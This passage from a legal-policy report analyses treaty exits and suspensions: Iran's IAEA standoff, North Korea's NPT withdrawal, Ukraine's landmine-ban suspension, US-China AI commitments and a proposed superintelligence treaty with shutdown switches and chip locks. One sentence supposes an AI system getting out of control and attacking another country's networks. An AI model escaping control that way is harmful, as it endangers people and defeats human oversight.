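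Iran's argument is stronger than Russia's in one respect, because the danger it describes was real and directly affected the inspected sites. The agency withdrew its staff for safety, and a second war followed eight months after the first. Iran could also invoke the rule on temporary impossibility.

But impossibility can excuse only what Iran is unable to do. Rubble may keep inspectors out of a bombed hall, but it does not prevent Iran from reporting on material it has moved elsewhere. Iran might answer that reporting where its uranium is stored would help anyone planning to bomb it. That is a serious practical concern, but the safeguards agreement does not make reporting depend on it.

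The law of countermeasures does not help Iran much either, because the agency did not attack Iran. Iran also made its promise not to build nuclear weapons to the other members of the NPT, most of which had no part in the strikes.

### Attempts to restore access

Iran and the agency came closest to a solution on 9 September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. The text is not public, but according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, it allowed for Iran's new approval procedures without changing either side's rights or duties under the safeguards agreement.

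Britain, France and Germany had begun restoring UN sanctions on Iran, citing its violations of the 2015 nuclear deal. After the sanctions returned on 28 September, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement but stay in the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). On 12 November the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the arrangement. After the agency's board passed a critical resolution later that month, Araghchi notified the agency that Iran considered the arrangement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

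The second war ended in June 2026 with a preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran. Grossi said that inspectors would eventually reach the enrichment sites under the agreement (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), but they did not. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance that month, and in September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the board's decision and can veto any resolution.

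Iran's conditions for readmitting inspectors have changed several times. In September 2026 its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. But Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), Eslami said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks. India's condition about terrorism at least concerned the other party to its treaty, whereas Iran wants the agency to condemn what two of its member states did, and a condemnation would not make another attack less likely.

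### How fast knowledge decayed

The United States lost its knowledge of Russia's arsenal slowly. At the start of 2024, sixteen months after Russia's last declaration, American analysts could still rule out any large violation and were unsure about only a small number of warheads out of about 1,550. In Iran, the agency lost track of the material that mattered most almost at once. Nearly fifteen months later, its latest estimate was still the one for 13 June 2025, and it could not put limits on how much the true figure might have changed.

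The difference comes partly from what the inspectors were counting. Silos, submarines and bombers are large, and loading many more warheads onto submarines takes months, but a truck can carry a few hundred kilograms of uranium. The United States also had its own satellites and decades of experience watching Russian forces, while the agency depends heavily on access to sites.

The comparison is imperfect because Iran's nuclear sites had been bombed, unlike Russia's missile bases. Even if Iran had cooperated fully from July 2025, the agency would still lack some information, since nobody can quickly measure material buried under a collapsed building. But cooperation would have given the agency Iran's own account of the stockpile, which it could have begun to check.

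Restoring verification would also be harder in Iran than under New START. If Russia had returned to New START, one data exchange would have given the United States a new total, and inspectors could have started checking it at Russian bases soon afterwards. Inspectors in Iran would have to find the uranium, weigh it and analyse samples. If the total fell short of 440.9 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the missing part had been destroyed, buried or hidden.

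## Exit clauses under pressure: North Korea and the nuclear treaty, Ukraine and the landmine ban

Iran halted inspections but said it would stay in the NPT. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal, and governments still disagree about whether it left. The treaty has an exit clause, so the dispute is about whether North Korea used it properly. Ukraine faced a different obstacle in 2025 because the international ban on anti-personnel landmines has an exit clause, but a state at war cannot leave until the war is over.

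### North Korea's notice of 1993

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test that New START set. The state must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events in it. Finke notes that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. Article X lets nobody refuse the notice, but the three months give other governments time to negotiate or press the state to stay.

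North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force until April 1992. Inspectors' samples then suggested that the country had separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint US-South Korean military exercise and what it called the agency's bias.

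The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. In Resolution 825 of 11 May, the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York. On 11 June they issued a joint statement in which North Korea said it had decided to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

North Korea had suspended only its withdrawal from the treaty, so its duties should have continued in full. Instead it claimed a special status and used that claim to limit what inspectors could do. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze until December 2002.

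### One day of notice

The 1994 deal collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

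Neither Article X nor the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties mentions pausing a notice of withdrawal, though the Convention lets a state revoke one before it takes effect. North Korea could argue that it had never revoked its notice and that the other parties had known this for almost ten years. The counterargument is that Article X requires a state to explain its reasons three months before it leaves, and North Korea's complaints in 2003 were mostly new. If a paused notice never expired, any party could also give notice once, pause it on the last day and keep a permanent right to leave overnight, so the notice period would give the other parties no warning.

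The disagreement over whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect after one day or three months soon lost much of its practical importance. Even if the January 2003 announcement counts as a new notice, North Korea left on 10 April 2003. Article X does not require a state to be in compliance before it leaves, though some governments objected that North Korea was trying to escape the consequences of breaking its safeguards agreement. A state that leaves is still responsible for its earlier violations, as the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 of 2009.

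Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but its members have been less definite. When the NPT's parties met in Geneva in 2003, the chair avoided a debate on North Korea's status by keeping its nameplate himself. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that the exit was still open to question. It also demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty, which suggests that it had left. The Council ordered North Korea to act in accordance with the duties of NPT parties without settling whether it was still one.

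This vagueness probably suits many governments. If they accepted that North Korea had left lawfully, they would confirm that a state can build a nuclear programme while it is a member of the treaty and then leave. If they insisted that it was still a member, the treaty would have a member that openly tests nuclear weapons.

The treaty's three-month notice period was useful in 1993. It gave diplomats a deadline, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it. The talks that followed led to an eight-year freeze on plutonium production, although the threat of withdrawal might have produced talks without a fixed notice period. Inspectors did not get into the two disputed sites during the three months, and the threat remained because North Korea could still revive its notice.

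In 2003 the notice period achieved very little. North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit, so even a full three months' notice would have passed without monitoring. The Security Council adopted no resolution on North Korea's weapons until July 2006.

### The landmine ban and its wartime rule

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Russia, China and the United States never joined, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

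Article 20 allows a member to withdraw by notifying the other members, the Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who, as the treaty's depositary, keeps its records and passes on its notices. The withdrawal normally takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end cannot leave until the conflict is over. Robert Kolb, a law professor at the University of Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that other treaties on the conduct of war contain the same rule. Without it, a government could drop a ban on a weapon just when it most wanted to use that weapon.

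Five countries near Russia left the landmine ban through its normal withdrawal procedure. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's members' meeting. None of the five was at war, so their withdrawals took effect six months after notice, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. The other members said they regretted the decisions but accepted that the five were exercising a right under Article 20.

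### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005 and had 6.4 million anti-personnel mines the following year. It still had about 3.4 million in 2020, long after its four-year deadline for destroying them. These figures come from the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity. They add that Ukraine asked the other members in 2016 and 2018 to address the problem of a non-member attacking a member, and that nobody responded.

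On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. Three days later a member of parliament, Fedir Venislavskyi, told reporters that the wartime rule would delay a withdrawal but that he still expected the government to draft a law "formally denouncing" the treaty, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025). On 11 July the government instead submitted a bill to suspend the treaty, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine moves to exit landmine treaty amid Russian threat* (2025).

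Parliament passed the bill on 15 July with 299 votes. The suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression has fully ended, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Parliament Approves Suspension of Ottawa Treaty*. The bill's explanatory note has a looser condition, the end of the "threat of attack". Russia might stop fighting long before Ukraine felt safe from another attack.

In a one-sentence notice to the UN Secretary-General on 18 July, Ukraine wrote that it had decided to suspend the landmine convention from 17 July "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Ukraine did not cite an article or give a reason, as the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025) shows. Ukraine's law on the suspension relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's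 *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's heavy use of mines had given the aggressor an unfair advantage. According to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, the bill's note listed two more changes. One was the failure of the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 document in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The other was an alleged Russian intention to destroy the Ukrainian nation.

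### How strong is the legal case?

Kolb rejects all but one of the Vienna Convention grounds that Ukraine might rely on. Russia cannot have breached a treaty it never joined. Even if it had joined, Article 60 does not let states respond to a breach by suspending a humanitarian treaty's protections for people. Complying with the ban put Ukraine at a disadvantage but was not impossible.

Ukraine's remaining argument is that circumstances have changed. Kolb thinks this argument is possible but "quite uncertain", and notes that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force. In Ukraine's favour, he argues that a state loses this ground only if the parties actually foresaw the change, not merely if they could have. The arbitrators in the Indus case applied a stricter test, rejecting India's list of changes partly because the changes were foreseeable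 in 1960. Ukraine might also have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would not have to fight a neighbour that was free to lay mines.

The main difficulty is that the convention was meant to apply in wartime. Article 20 shows that its drafters expected some member at war to want to leave and decided to hold it to the ban. Zavorotko and Plotnikov reply that nobody foresaw more than ten years of aggression by a non-member against a member. That is probably true of this war, but Ukraine ratified the treaty knowing that Russia, its largest neighbour, had not joined. Ukraine also kept treating the treaty as in force for eleven years after Russia first attacked in 2014, and a state can lose the right to invoke a change of circumstances by doing so. Its appeals in 2016 and 2018 help its case because they show that it had not silently accepted the situation.

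Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that Article 62 is irrelevant because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves armed conflict outside the Convention's scope. Article 73 leaves open questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities between states, but it does not clearly stop a state from citing other changes, such as the failure of a security assurance. This objection is therefore less convincing than the one based on Article 20.

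Ukraine could also argue, as Russia might have about New START, that a right to leave includes a right to suspend. Kolb accepts this in principle, but says the suspension must meet the conditions for withdrawal. Those conditions would delay Ukraine's suspension until the war ended, when Ukraine would no longer need it.

Ukraine also skipped the procedure in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, which requires a state to tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and normally to give them at least three months to object. If one objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Ukraine sent its notice on 18 July, a day after the suspension had begun. It could claim special urgency, which shortens the wait but does not remove the duty to seek a settlement if a party objects.

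### The other members' response

In a cautious first official reaction on 31 July 2025, the Japanese diplomat Tomiko Ichikawa, president of the members' meeting, expressed "deep concern" in the *Statement by the 22MSP President* but promised only to clarify how the suspension fitted with the convention and other international law. Campaigners wanted a firmer answer, and in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic urged members to confirm formally at their December meeting that the treaty does not permit suspension.

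Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October, one day short of three months after Ukraine's notice. Norway followed on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. The October dates suggest that some governments were watching the three-month period in Article 65. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and use of mines, but told Ukraine that its announcement had "no legal effect".

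The members met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. After what Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* calls challenging negotiations, they affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further, and invited it to a dialogue. Ukraine did not attend the meeting, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Statement on Compliance* (2025) called its absence deeply concerning. The five departing states did attend, since their six-month notice periods had not ended.

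The decision is narrow. The members interpreted the convention but did not say whether Article 62 could justify a suspension on other grounds. The meeting is also not a court, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov had predicted in October that Ukraine would hardly treat its opinion as authoritative. Still, the decision keeps attention on Ukraine's legal duties and makes it harder for another member to cite the suspension as an accepted precedent.

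It has not changed what Ukraine does. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*, an assessment by a group that monitors mine clearance, accuses the country of using, producing and stockpiling anti-personnel mines, and calls these the most serious violations in the convention's history, though it says Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. Ukraine has continued to clear mined land, as the treaty also requires.

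### Did the closed exit lead to the suspension?

Six countries decided within about two months that they could no longer accept the landmine ban because of Russia. Five of them withdrew, but Ukraine, the only one at war, suspended the treaty instead. The war seems to explain Ukraine's choice, since its president had first decreed a withdrawal and the government turned to suspension within two weeks, while politicians and campaigners were pointing out that a withdrawal could not take effect.

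Ukraine gave another reason in the bill's explanatory note: withdrawal was not "advisable" because Ukraine shared the convention's principles and intended to comply again once the threat had passed. A government has an interest in saying this, but Ukraine's later conduct gives the claim some support. Ukraine could also have given notice of withdrawal, which would have freed it from the ban as soon as the war ended, but according to Mine Action Review it had not done so by August 2026. The wartime rule may therefore explain why Ukraine dropped its first plan, while the wish to comply again explains why it has not given notice since.

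Comparing Ukraine with its neighbours cannot show why it chose suspension, because the war both blocked withdrawal and made Ukraine want mines immediately. Without the wartime rule, Ukraine would have had to wait six months to withdraw, and might still have chosen suspension because it was faster.

Other cases show that states sometimes suspend a treaty even when they could withdraw from it. Russia and Iran both had an exit clause and chose to suspend instead. India better fits the inference that states suspend because they cannot withdraw, since the Indus treaty gave it no way to leave alone. But India's and Russia's suspensions put pressure on the other party to the treaty, while Ukraine's could not do this to Russia, which never joined the landmine ban.

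The North Korean and Ukrainian cases also cannot show how often exit clauses fail. Both are known because something went wrong, and a list of disputed exits leaves out governments that considered leaving but stayed because the procedure was slow or embarrassing. The 1993 North Korean crisis alone cannot show whether six or twelve months' notice would have worked better than three.

The wartime rule may also have affected Ukraine's neighbours. Because it applies to any state that is at war when its six months' notice ends, a country that waits to withdraw until an attack looks likely may be too late. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, Estonia would have had to keep the ban until the war was over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Kolb worries that other states may draw a similar lesson and refuse to join such treaties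 at all.

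## AI commitments now in place between rival states

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not signed a treaty on AI. Since 2024 their leaders have made several smaller commitments, which appear only in press statements and interviews. Unlike the draft treaties that researchers have proposed, these commitments do not limit the AI systems that either country may build.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

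Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the earliest of these commitments in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In the White House's words, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government included the same point in its summary of the meeting. The two leaders also called for care in developing military AI.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Both countries can still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or suggest targets, where an error could mislead the person who decides. The statement also required no change from the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders did not set up a way to verify compliance, and neither country lets the other inspect how it would order a nuclear strike.

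### The incident channel and the dialogue

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, each government published a list of results, including a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both the American and Chinese passages on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

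The two versions are nearly identical, but they use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. A later American government could read the term in the researchers' sense and argue that the channel does not cover accidents with ordinary systems. The versions also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the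 Chinese one.

Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in June 1963 by signing a memorandum. Its annex specified the equipment and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two governments involved in the AI channel have published nothing comparable.

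Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, as the September visit ended, that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. The lists published soon afterwards did not change that, because they are separate announcements, not a text both sides signed. The American and Chinese militaries did promise on the same occasion to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

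### Have the dialogue and the channel begun?

China and the United States had held one session of the dialogue before their leaders announced it. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

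It is less clear whether the November session took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

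Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. But the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a dialogue session or a working channel, and neither does Reuters' account of Bessent's remarks to CNBC the next day. The channel may therefore still be only a plan.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump told NBC that the leaders had discussed superintelligence at the Shenzhen meeting and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Although the headline reports an agreement, Trump described a shared opinion and named no action that either country would take. On the same day, he said in a speech that he opposed strong regulation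 of the technology and would not allow it.

The other commitment concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would let a commander approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

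The Chinese readout does not mention military AI or guardrails, so it does not settle which version is right. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is broader than anything Bessent described, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

China may well accept Bessent's account, which fits what Xi said. But if Chinese forces later used an autonomous weapon, the United States could not cite a Chinese promise that ruled it out. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower, but both governments put it in writing. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

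### Why these commitments need no exit clause

All these promises appear to be political commitments, meaning that the governments did not intend them to be legally binding. In a 1978 case about the Aegean Sea, the International Court of Justice said that even a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and circumstances. Greece had relied on an unsigned communiqué that its prime minister and Turkey's had given to the press, but the judges found that it did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to court. The American and Chinese announcements would be even harder to treat as treaties, because there is no joint text and the promises are vague.

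A political commitment creates no legal duty, so a government can drop it at any time without an exit clause, notice or a reason. The government does not have to prove a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, or rely on an ambiguous word such as "abeyance".

Breaking a political promise is not an unlawful act, so the other side cannot claim compensation or take countermeasures. It can still respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful steps such as cancelling a visit or refusing visas.

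### What dropping one costs

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that leaving a political commitment can still have serious consequences. The US State Department told Congress that year that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages.

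The United States also lost some of its influence over how others enforced the deal. In August 2020 it tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran, using a right that a Security Council resolution gave to the deal's participants. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, most arguing that the United States was no longer a participant.

The AI commitments involve a smaller exchange than the Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Each side of that deal had something valuable to take back. Neither the United States nor China has given up any computing power or type of model, so a government that dropped the incident channel would gain little beyond showing its anger and avoiding awkward questions about its own accidents.

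A state that cut off the dialogue would lose a source of warnings. If an AI system developed in one country got out of control and attacked networks in the other, the victim might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The loss would be greatest in a crisis, when a leader is also most likely to want to cut off contact.

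The United States or China could abandon an AI commitment without announcing it. The Geneva talks of May 2024 were meant to continue, but the two countries held no second round before Biden left office the following January. A channel for reporting incidents could lapse in the same way. Pakistan could see that India had stopped sending monthly river data, but if China sends no alerts, American officials cannot easily tell whether it has had no serious incidents or has decided not to report them. A scheduled test message would at least show that someone was still answering.

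### The link to trade and chips

The AI talks are closely tied to the two countries' economic disputes. In China's list of September's results, the AI item comes shortly after one on tariff cuts. China's commerce ministry placed the first dialogue "under" the trade consultations and said follow-up work would continue through those consultations. Bessent handles both subjects for the United States.

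This arrangement is useful because the trade officials meet often and have the authority to make deals. But it also makes it easy for each government to make AI safety conditional on other issues, as India did when it tied water to terrorism.

The trade truce is short. Under the 2025 trade deal, the United States delayed a rule on exports to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. So Washington was already bargaining with export controls, which it usually defends on security grounds. The leaders extended the truce by two months at the September summit, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and it now expires in January 2027.

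On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The meeting did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

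The AI commitments have so far survived one serious dispute over chips. China did not call off the summit in response, and Xi still asked for more cooperation on AI safety. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive" circles but said that the two sides remained in contact about the summit, according to China News Service (2026). Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use.

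Older cases are less encouraging. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including one on safety at sea, where a missed call could lead to a collision. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and other matters. The two countries' leaders did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023. In 2024, China suspended nuclear talks, again in response to events outside the subject of the talks.

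Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, according to AsiaOne. If those talks fail, the same officials will have to decide whether to keep talking about AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty on AI exists, but it does not bind the two rivals to each other. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems respect those three principles. The convention does not limit how powerful AI systems can be.

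The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, along with six smaller European countries. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that followed in 2025. China would need an invitation to join, because only the Council's members, the European Union and the other countries that helped to draft the convention can sign it without one. The Council can issue invitations only after the convention enters into force.

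The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. A year after the signing ceremony, it was still short of that number. The Biden administration signed the convention but did not ratify it, and Trump's opposition to global AI regulation, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), makes US ratification unlikely soon.

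Once a country has signed a treaty but before it ratifies, its main duty is to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did this in 2002 with a short letter about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

A country that has ratified can leave under Article 35 at any time, without giving a reason. Its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Council received notice, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. This is easier than leaving the NPT, which requires a state to explain its decision.

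A government may never need to use that exit for its most sensitive systems, because it could keep a military or intelligence system outside the AI convention's rules and remain a party in good standing. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The Indus treaty has no such exception, so India had to claim that the whole treaty was on hold.

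## Exit rules in proposed AI treaties

The Council of Europe's convention doesn't set binding limits on AI development. Researchers who want such limits have proposed different exit rules. The most detailed draft would let a country leave only after a year's notice and without its large AI computers. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that a country could leave on four months' notice.

### What the superintelligence draft restricts

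*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. It sets out the text of a possible agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades.

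The draft has three main limits:

- Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must first give written approval.
- Article V requires each country to put every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
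- Article VIII restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training methods and more efficient chips, because such advances would weaken a limit based on compute.

The training limit is strict enough that it would have barred the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the allowed computing power to train. Companies could still run existing models in the monitored facilities.

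An Executive Council governs the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body coordinates monitoring. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act.

### Leaving under Article XV

The agreement has no end date. Article XV lets a country withdraw on the same "supreme interests" test as the NPT and New START. Unlike those treaties, it does not require the withdrawing country to describe the extraordinary events in its notice.

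A country that wants to leave must notify the Technical Body twelve months in advance. During that year, it must help the Technical Body and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over all its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit, and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, by moving them to a Council-approved place abroad, or make them permanently inoperable. It would therefore also lose the data centres that run its existing AI services.

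By a rough calculation, a country that kept its large data centres could pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations on the day it left. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the limit. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take.

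A country that has left can also face the "protective actions" of Article XII, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties may take these actions against any country, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, the country taking action must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action for compliance with Article XII.

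The legal basis for using force is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and training an AI system is not obviously an armed attack. A country that had left the agreement could argue that a strike on its data centres was illegal even if the agreement had allowed it, because the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

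### Why the exit is so difficult

Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because if one country leaves and races towards superintelligence, others might follow. They point out that sanctions did not make North Korea give up nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They intend the twelve months to leave ample time for dealing with the chips, which should make other countries less likely to use force. They acknowledge that they could not readily find a duty this extensive in earlier treaties.

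They also suggest ways to make leaving harder still:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that need continuing approval from several countries. If a country withdrew, the others could stop approving its chips.
- Countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

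Unlike Article XV, these measures would not depend on the departing country's cooperation. But the switches and locks are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand secret tampering by a government that feared being caught. A country that had openly left would have less to fear, so the controls would have to be stronger. A shutdown switch would also let each government threaten the other's economy, which it might be tempted to do in a dispute about trade or Taiwan.

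### What the draft leaves out

Article XV covers withdrawal, but the draft has no clause on suspension. A government that wanted to pause its duties would need a ground in general treaty law, or it could declare them on hold without one, as India did. It would have a reason to try this, because the duty to give up chips begins only when a country gives notice of withdrawal. A country that claimed to be suspending the agreement could keep its chips.

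Article XII makes suspension riskier because protective actions can also be taken against members. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. But a government could refuse inspections and say it was still keeping to the limits, as Russia did under New START. The presumption would then apply only if others could show that the government had broken the limits, which would be hard without inspectors.

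The dispute procedure is fast but would do little against the two leading powers. A country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If one of them gave notice of withdrawal, it would apparently keep its veto for twelve months, including its veto over where its own chips should go.

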